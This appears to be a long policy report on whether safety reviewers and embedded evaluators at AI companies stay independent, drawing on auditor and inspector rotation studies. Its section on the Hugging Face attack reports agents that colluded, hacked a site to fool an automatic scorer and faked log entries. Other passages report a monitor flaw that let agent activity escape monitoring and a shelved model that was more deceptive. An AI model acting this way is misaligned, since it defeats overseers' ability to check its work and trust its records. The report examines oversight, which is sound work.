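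In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Drift towards complacency would not explain this increase. The change had little visible effect on the company's plans. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that around the same time Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. When Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, there was no outside review to compare with this assessment. He notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one but had not.

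METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is a broader assessment. According to The Decoder, the report documents dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. It could be used to test for drift if the companies' reviewers rated the seriousness of the same incidents without seeing METR's ratings.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

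At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on the company's premises studying the attack. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, although OpenAI had drawn on their work.

In both accounts, agents given tasks that were often impossible found a way to communicate, looked for ways to cheat and broke into Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, whereas people had thought there were one or two.

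OpenAI and METR differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI and METR also differ about the records. OpenAI said that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the ones it noticed were small experiments. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

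Neither difference is clear evidence of bias, since both versions are embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier scenario" is more favourable to the company. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But by its own figures, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and some of the behaviour behind the attack had become more common during training. Several parts of the combination were therefore not rare, though the combination itself may still have been. The scope agreed with METR did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, so there is no outside judgement to compare with the most favourable part of OpenAI's account.

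OpenAI was frank about other things, including the alerts it had failed to act on, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. A company's report also passes through managers and lawyers, so it is evidence of what the company was willing to publish. The reviewers who worked on it may have been more critical of the company than the published text.

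### How independent the comparison is

Three reviews and one investigation, covering two companies, are too few to show a trend. All four come from METR, and in each case the company gave METR access and had some control over what METR could publish. Anthropic could veto the May 2026 review, although it removed nothing. If a company had blocked a harsher review, we might never know, so the published cases may show more agreement than there is.

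METR wrote that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It said these concerns had affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the Hugging Face investigation, though it stands by its conclusions. If outsiders drift too, comparing insiders with them will understate the insiders' drift.

The outsiders also belong to largely the same social circle as the insiders, as Benton's move to METR illustrates. People who learned about AI risk from the same colleagues may agree because they share assumptions. But this circle worries about AI more than most people do, so its agreement that a model poses very little risk is stronger evidence than the same judgement from people who had never taken the danger seriously. A better comparison would add qualified people with no ties to the field, perhaps from aviation or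 drug safety, and have them write down a probability before seeing anyone else's.

### Safety rules close to their thresholds

Old versions of a safety framework stay on record, so we can see how the rules have changed without relying on anyone's memory. If a company relaxes a rule just before a model would break it, the model passes because the rule changed, not because its test results improved. But executives set the rules, so we can't tell from a change whether reviewers agreed with it or were overruled.

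Anthropic has changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* when close to a threshold at least twice. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a new model, the company narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the Hugging Face investigation, publicly criticised the change as a weakening.

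The second change was larger. The policy in force in 2025, which Bowman and colleagues quote, required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels" if a model passed a certain threshold. In February 2026, when it was struggling to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research, the company adopted a new policy built around regular Risk Reports. In the first of these, it said that if it became less confident about the model's limits, it would need to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive, which is a much lighter duty than showing that a risk is acceptable.

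Anthropic also gave up its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. Coxon described this strategic belief among Anthropic's staff, and here it was a reason for changing a rule.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came under similar pressure. The 2025 version required the company to stop developing any model that reached the critical level for cyberattacks until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it had a model close to that level. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated critical. Only a small group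 of trusted testers got access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

Critics think companies loosen their rules as soon as following them becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. The companies say they are correcting rules they wrote before they understood the technology. They have a case, because the early thresholds were guesses and some proved almost impossible to test. OpenAI can also argue that it followed the spirit of its rule. It says in its account of Astra's development that it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back larger training runs until it had set higher standards for safety and security.

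The direction of the changes would help distinguish these explanations. A company only correcting mistakes should tighten its rules about as often as it loosens them, sometimes even when the tighter rule delays a model it wants to release. Researchers could also show experts pairs of old and new rules without saying which came first, and ask which would have stopped more models. If the later rule were nearly always weaker, and companies usually made the change within months of reaching a threshold, the critics would have the better explanation. Even then, competition could explain the changes without anyone's beliefs having changed.

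### The model OpenAI shelved

At least one recent decision by OpenAI went against its commercial interests. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

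Tests by OpenAI's reviewers stopped this model's release while the company was preparing for a stock-market listing. If the reviewers had come to accept whatever OpenAI wanted to sell, they would probably have found a reason to pass the model. OpenAI had recently made such a result harder to ignore by introducing, for GPT-6 Astra, an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

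The decision is weaker evidence about gradual drift. It came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when everyone at OpenAI had reason to be careful, and customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay may not have hurt it much. The evidence may also have been too clear to explain away. If OpenAI published the same test results for all three models, newcomers could decide which they would release without knowing which one OpenAI had shelved, and then compare their decisions with OpenAI's.

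## Does rotating reviewers keep them independent?

Newcomers who reassess old decisions can reveal belief drift after it has happened. Rotation, which moves reviewers to a different team, client or site after a fixed period, might prevent some of it by bringing in newcomers regularly. Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already rotate. Studies of inspectors give some reason to think rotation helps, but studies of auditors are almost evenly split, and several found that the work gets worse for a while after a handover. The time limits in those professions would also affect hardly anyone at an AI company, because few people have worked there that long.

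### Why moving people on might help

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against rotation. An auditor who deals with the same managers every year may grow close to them and unconsciously start to feel part of their team, and so trust their work too much. She may also repeat last year's checks out of habit. Rotation ends the relationship before this goes too far, and her successor may notice things she had stopped seeing. The successor also has no earlier approvals to defend, which matters if small concessions build up, as the theory of moral seduction predicts.

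Rotation can also change how a reviewer works before she leaves. If she knows someone else will soon go through her files, she has a reason to be careful in her last year, whether or not she suspects herself of bias.

Auditors who are rotated out take their knowledge of the client with them. A new auditor needs time to understand the client's business and may miss serious errors while she is learning. An auditor who will have to leave soon has less reason to learn, since much of what she finds out will be useless elsewhere. Rotating only the partner, the senior auditor who leads the work, keeps the rest of the team and most of what it knows. But a new partner may hesitate to contradict a colleague from her own firm. A new firm can object more freely, though it starts out knowing less about the client.

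### The limits in force

| Reviewer | Longest stay |
|---|---|
| Lead audit partner, United States | 5 years, then 5 years away |
| Lead audit partner, European Union | 7 years |
| Audit firm, European Union | 10 years |
| Manager supervising a large bank for the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 5 years |
| Examiner in charge at a small bank, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 2 examinations in a row |
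| Resident inspector at an American nuclear plant | 7 years |

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress cut the time a partner may audit the same company from seven years to five. It also increased the time the partner must then stay away from two years to five (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014, *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*). The United States has never made companies change audit firms. Its audit regulator raised the idea in 2011, and most of the 684 letters it received opposed it. The European Union has required both partner and firm rotation since June 2016 for listed companies, banks and insurers.

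The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, is the exception among bank supervisors. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a 2024 report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The FDIC rotated the examiners who led inspections but let the case managers who oversaw large banks stay with the same bank for years. GAO wanted the case managers to rotate too, because they have a key role in decisions and could become close to a bank's management.

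Nuclear inspectors' working conditions are the nearest match to those of an AI company's internal reviewers, because the inspectors are based at the plant they inspect. Their agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997), wrote that a five-year limit on postings seemed to have helped keep them objective, but it was already planning to try seven years to balance objectivity against experience. Seven years was the maximum in the manual it issued later (NRC, 2013). Guidance published in June (NRC, 2026) adds a milder measure, requiring each resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting a different site "to enhance objectivity". A new inspector usually overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months.

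That overlap preserves knowledge, but it could also pass on the old inspector's outlook. An AI company could reduce this problem by asking each new reviewer to write down her own judgement of a model before she reads or hears her predecessor's.

### Audits before and after a handover

Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from China, where researchers obtained normally confidential records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. This fits well with the theory that departing partners correct problems before their successors can find them, and that new partners notice problems their predecessors let pass.

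A much larger American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found almost no such effect. It used confidential data from the audit regulator for 2008 to 2014 and, according to CPA Practice Advisor, covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. Audit teams worked more hours after a change of partner, but the increase faded. Firms also had the next partner shadow the current one before the change, so the new partner's perspective may not have been very fresh.

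The result is evidence against a rapid loss of independence among audit partners. But a five-year limit was in force, so the data can't show what would have happened to partners who stayed for ten years. The limit may even be the reason no decline was found.

Other studies found that rotation does harm. Litt and colleagues compared the first two years under a new American audit partner with the last two under the old one, and found that financial reporting quality was lower under the new partner, especially at larger clients. Quality stayed lower for about a year at the four biggest audit firms and for at least three years at the others.

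Italy has made companies change audit firms since 1975, currently every nine years. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran and colleagues) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New firms worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, but more than made up the discount in later years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors were most cautious in the three years before they had to hand over.

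The Italian auditors could have improved because they had learned the business, because a successor was about to see their work, or both. Belief drift alone would produce the opposite pattern, since an auditor who was adopting her client's outlook should become more lenient each year. Drift could still have been happening if the other effects were larger.

Very short terms seem to make audits worse. Italy also limits audit partners to seven years, so a firm that stays for nine needs a second partner, who may have only two years left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* that audit quality was lower when the partner had the shorter term. They had predicted this because such a partner gains little from getting to know the client.

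Results from the wider European reform are mixed. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida, in which companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation after the 2014 law than before. But the law changed several things at once, and companies that had kept their auditors for longer had better accounts. This may be because well-run companies have less reason to change auditors before they have to.

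Florio's review covers 128 studies of auditor rotation published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 supported rotation, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed. These counts are limited evidence about independence. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with changing audit firms, 52 came from countries that had never required it, and many of the American ones used the length of the relationship between auditor and client as a stand-in for rotation. Only 12 of the 128 were mainly about independence. Most measured the quality of audits or accounts, which depends on both the auditor's knowledge and her impartiality. If rotation made auditors more independent but less well informed, such studies could easily find no effect.

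### Inspectors who return to the same site

The clearest sign that familiarity weakens a check comes from medical device factories. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tracked US Food and Drug Administration inspections and later product recalls over seven years. A bad inspection predicted a recall well when the investigator was new to the plant, but less well the more often she had been there before. The risk of a recall at any given time was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after her first, and 57% higher after her third, whatever she had reported.

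Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that the results suggest a risk of complacency (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). Another possible explanation is that the agency sent the same inspector back to plants already in trouble, which would raise the recall rate on later visits through no fault of hers, though it is harder to see why that would make her findings less accurate. Plant managers may also have learned what she looked for and prepared for it.

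The 57% figure is the less certain of the two, because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. In almost three quarters of all repeat visits, no other investigator had inspected the plant since the same investigator's previous visit. Ball and colleagues propose rotating investigators or changing the order in which they visit, so that a different person might inspect the plant in between.

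Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, examined Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations than returning inspectors. Some of the difference arose because some inspectors are stricter than others wherever they go, but some came from seeing the restaurant for the first time.

None of this shows that the returning inspectors had changed their beliefs. One may have come to trust the plant, while another may have been bored and skipped checks. Rotation would help in both cases, so an agency can justify it without knowing which is more common. The loss of accuracy seems to begin with the second visit, long before a five- or seven-year limit would apply.

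### Banks with two sets of supervisors

Many American banks are chartered by a state, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this arrangement to compare how the two judged the same bank. The law fixes whose turn it is, so neither side can choose the easy cases. The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, each examined every 12 or 18 months (American Banker, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*).

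Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when a federal examiner was in charge. State supervisors reversed some of the downgrades when their turn came. Their leniency was associated with more bank failures and less repayment of government aid.

The study suggests that the state supervisors differed because they gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They may also have been closer to their banks, but the study does not point to that as the cause. This looks like a difference in what each agency was trying to protect. Because the difference was there from the start, it is not evidence of drift.

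Alternation is still useful for detecting drift. Two independent bodies that judge the same company by the same rules will expose any lasting difference between them, which a single reviewer can't do. But if both have equal power, the more lenient one can undo the other's work. An AI company that alternated between two review teams would need a rule that a team could lift a restriction only on new evidence.

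### How long is too long at an AI company?

David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, wrote that his three and a half years there had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A five-year rotation limit would therefore affect almost nobody there, and a seven-year limit even fewer. Tenures could be this short even if nobody leaves, because most of the staff at a company that is hiring fast are recent arrivals.

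Years may be the wrong way to measure a reviewer's tenure. Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), or about one every three and a half months. An American audit partner must move on after signing off five sets of annual accounts. At Robinson's pace, a reviewer would reach five launches in less than 18 months. If drift comes from defending one's own past approvals, the number of launches matters more and AI reviewers could drift several times as fast as auditors, whereas time matters more if drift comes from friendships and a sense of belonging.

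Some influence may come early. Participants in the experiments adopted a side in under an hour, and a New York Fed employee described signs of capture within three weeks. Rotation can't do much about influence this fast, because each new reviewer would be affected almost as soon as she arrived. It helps with influence that grows over time, but nobody has measured how much of the influence at an AI company is of that kind.

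An 18-month limit would also leave reviewers little time to do their best work. The nuclear agency's three-month handover would take up nearly a whole launch cycle, and the American and Italian audit studies suggest that reviewers do weaker work for a year or more after taking over. A team on that schedule might never include anyone fully competent.

It would need a larger pool of experts too. If a reviewer serves for $T$ years and must then stay away for $C$ years, the number of qualified people needed to fill each post is

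$$1 + \frac{C}{T}$$

The American audit rule, five years on and five off, requires two people for each post. With 18 months on and five years off, each post requires more than four, so a company with 30 reviewers would need 130 qualified people. Accounting firms manage because they have many clients, so a partner who leaves one can move to another. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and reviewers who know such models well have few other places to work. FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs* reports that GAO recommends rotation but has a similar worry, that too many rules could reduce the number of people willing to become examiners.

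A week at another site, as the nuclear inspectors do, would be easier to arrange. A reviewer of biological risks could spend a few weeks a year on another team's cybersecurity assessment, or swap files with a colleague for one launch in three. This would not end anyone's attachment to the company, but it would give each file a reader who had not approved the previous one, which seems to be much of what a first-time inspector offers.

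### Rotation inside a company

A reviewer who moves to another team inside an AI company still has the same employer, chief executive and company shares. The move separates her from her past decisions and from developers she has befriended, so it may interrupt the build-up of small concessions. It doesn't weaken the belief that her company is more responsible than its rivals, because her new colleagues believe it too.

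Moving people between safety and product teams could make reviewers less independent. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, a worried reviewer who joined a product team would soon become calmer, then more worried again after returning to the safety team. But if many people made the same move, the safety team would have become calmer too. She might also have to review a product that she had helped build or that her friends were still working on.

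Moving between product and safety work also has benefits. A former product engineer knows where developers cut corners, and a safety researcher who has shipped a product may propose safeguards that people will use. A company could keep most of these benefits by letting people switch but barring them for a year or two from reviewing anything they had worked on. It could also have a core of reviewers who never switch, since King's experiment and the Dutch survey both suggest that a strong professional group offers some protection.

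High staff turnover can't replace planned rotation, because the people who resign tend to be the most worried. A rotation rule moves everyone, whatever they believe, which is closer to the random turnover that helped March's simulated organisation.

### Rotation between companies and government

Moving to a rival would break a reviewer's tie to her employer and might weaken the belief that only one company can be trusted. Someone who has heard colleagues at two companies each say that only theirs can be trusted may take the claim less seriously the second time. Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and called neither responsible, though he is only one case. A formal exchange of reviewers looks unlikely, because each company would be sending a rival someone who knew its unreleased models and security weaknesses. The reviewer would also be joining another group with much the same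 assumptions about why it has to compete.

Working in government for a time would put more distance between a reviewer and the industry. Paul Christiano and Jasmine Wang have both worked on AI safety for governments as well as for OpenAI. But officials may be lenient with companies that used to employ them or could hire them later, a problem known as the revolving door.

Studies of the revolving door disagree, partly because future employers want different things. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively. This is a good way to impress a firm that needs skilled litigators. By contrast, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted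 more patents to the firms that later hired them. In the banking study, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

An AI company might hire a government evaluator because she is good at finding faults or because she has been easy to deal with, and the prospect of a job would affect her work differently depending on which reason she expected. These studies are about incentives, so they don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. The Dutch survey's finding about supervisors' earlier careers is more relevant to beliefs, and it suggests that an evaluator recruited from an AI company may bring some of the company's outlook with her.

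Agencies can at least track where departing staff go. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC did not ask departing examiners about their next jobs. The agency therefore could not tell whose recent work to check for signs of lost independence (regreport.info, *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'*, 2020). The FDIC began a three-year pilot to collect the information. Government institutes that test AI models could do the same and, whenever an evaluator leaves to work for a company, have someone else reread her last few assessments of it.

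## Can outside evaluators placed inside an AI company stay independent?

An outside body pays an embedded evaluator and decides what she works on, whereas a reviewer who rotates within a company keeps the same employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host such evaluators in autumn 2026. The terms mostly guard against attempts by a company to hide evidence or block a finding, and do little to stop evaluators from gradually adopting the company's beliefs. The nearest precedent is somewhat concerning, since reporters who travelled with American units in Iraq wrote more favourably about the military within days.

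### What only an insider can learn

As Apollo Research argued, a tester who has only the finished model can't examine how the company uses it internally. The company could build a copy of its systems for her to test. But she might struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI.

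The first trial of embedding showed what an evaluator without inside access might miss. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR also described a flaw that let a change to a single setting make the system misclassify agents' activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

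Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and rewards, and the developer's responses to warning signs. An evaluator who was present when a warning came in could record that day whether she would have stopped the work. If OpenAI had hosted such an evaluator in June, we would now have an outside opinion of the security alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack, from someone who did not know the attack would follow.

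Evaluators on site can also attend meetings, read internal messages and notice when a document doesn't match what people do. Charnock and colleagues add that employees may tell evaluators about worries they haven't raised with managers. Embedded evaluators could therefore discover self-censorship, which is very hard to detect from outside, but only if employees can speak to them without the company finding out.

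### The agreements of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

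Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The terms had been different for an earlier METR review, which was published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to stop that review's publication, though it removed nothing.

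OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. METR explains its rights at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Apollo Research describes its rights at OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

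| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts |
| Money and shares | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in it | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
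| What the company may cut from reports | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators may say about the cuts | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How the cuts affect the conclusions | Whether the cuts affected the conclusions |

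Anthropic's terms are broader. In the first assessment under them, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR still disagreed with Anthropic on one point, writing in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

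It is encouraging that METR said so only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it. Motivated reasoning can most easily distort how people interpret ambiguous evidence like this, and outsiders can't see the evidence to judge it for themselves. If METR's judgement had shifted, readers of the published report would have little chance of noticing.

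Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, had warned about this kind of problem a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" that AI is safe. Companies don't make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, whereas financial auditors can at least apply shared accounting rules. Cotra thinks the field can't develop proper standards while evaluators' judgement is opaque.

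### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of its pledge

At OpenAI, each partner has a narrow task. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, for instance whether training rewards such attempts and whether they would show in the models' written reasoning. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch faults such as deception.

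Much of the criticism concerns access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four partners seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

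Apollo can't publish what it learns from approved conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction is reasonable because it keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report. But together with the approved list, it will make the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from less likely to speak. Someone who has kept quiet in front of her managers is unlikely to approach Apollo if they will learn about it, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute involving contact with outsiders.

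Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners and notes that nobody forced the company to make these agreements, but says the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as honouring the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the stronger promise of 12 September. He suspects the company is retreating from that promise and hopes he is wrong. Transluce supports his reading of the terms, since it says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

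OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedding evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz is right about the pledge as Altman worded it. It should be clearer whether the company is retreating or starting slowly once we can see the terms of the second assessment.

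Narrow terms help independence in one way, because an evaluator who visits for six weeks and can't read Slack has little chance to absorb the company's outlook. But she also depends more on the evidence OpenAI selects. Transluce will at least publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

### Money and the wish to be invited back

Some evaluators have protected themselves fairly well against ordinary financial pressure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. A body with that much money can risk annoying a company, but its staff may still favour the company, as the flat-fee advisers in Moore's experiment favoured their clients.

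Outside evaluators depend on access to a company's models more than they depend on money. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models has few places to do so, and its staff would lose the most interesting part of their work if a company stopped inviting them. Even without a threat from the company, an evaluator may be thinking about next year's visit when deciding whether a finding is serious.

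Other arrangements leave more obvious conflicts of interest. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may still make the models safer, but they are more like staff lent to OpenAI to help with its work than like inspectors.

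Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to want people to trust the models. Accounting firms had a similar problem when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

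### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and an evaluator should settle in advance: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms apply, what to publish, and where to take serious concerns. Their recommendations would make it much harder for a company to obstruct an evaluator. The recommendations were not mainly meant to protect the evaluator's judgement from the company's influence, and one might put that judgement at greater risk.

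They recommend that evaluators first examine the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. A fixed list stops the company from steering evaluators towards its strongest work. The choice of area also affects how much bias can influence the findings. An evaluator can test a monitor by trying to get something past it, and if she succeeds, the result is hard to explain away. Whether a model has good intentions is much more ambiguous, so her wishes could influence her answer more.

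They want evaluators to see whatever a senior alignment researcher at the company can see, and the company to explain any refusal of a request. This protects against obstruction, but it also brings evaluators into the same meetings and conversations as the employees whose judgement they are supposed to check.

The recommendation on duration conflicts most directly with independence. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, because models change quickly and evaluators need to see whether the company fixes the problems they find. Continuous assessment also prevents a company from hiding a problem until the evaluators leave. But the same person could then spend years among the staff. An outside body could stay at the company permanently while replacing individual evaluators every year or so, which would keep the assessment continuous and limit each evaluator's exposure to the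 company's beliefs.

They discuss regular visits, visits after incidents and unannounced visits. An unannounced visit stops the company from tidying up beforehand, but it doesn't change what the evaluator already believes. An investigation after an incident might help her judgement more, because she has to examine a failure that she and the company both missed.

The terms of an assessment cover the evaluator's legal protection and independence. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods, which bar people from certain jobs for a time after they leave, mainly as a way to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival. If a rule covered only rivals, an evaluator could still go straight to work for the company she had assessed. They also cite an American banking rule that addresses this problem by making some senior examiners wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised.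 OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflicts and cooling-off periods, so the company has at least recognised the issue.

They recommend publishing detailed reports at least every three months, with the evaluator controlling the text and the company allowed to remove only sensitive information. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not assess. METR reserves the right to disclose whether a company has removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. These rights let readers know that evidence is missing, but to check the evaluator's reasoning, and so be protected against drift, readers would need the evidence itself to be published.

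Charnock and colleagues also suggest that, to reassure companies that fear embarrassment, a contract could let a company withdraw before the findings come out. This would weaken all of the above, because the public would see only the assessments that companies had been willing to complete. In its September principles, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI asks for something milder, time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

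Finally, they propose that an evaluator with a serious concern take it first to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government. Transluce can already take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted report. But an evaluator that had come to share the company's beliefs would see no reason to use such a route.

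### Reporters with American units in Iraq

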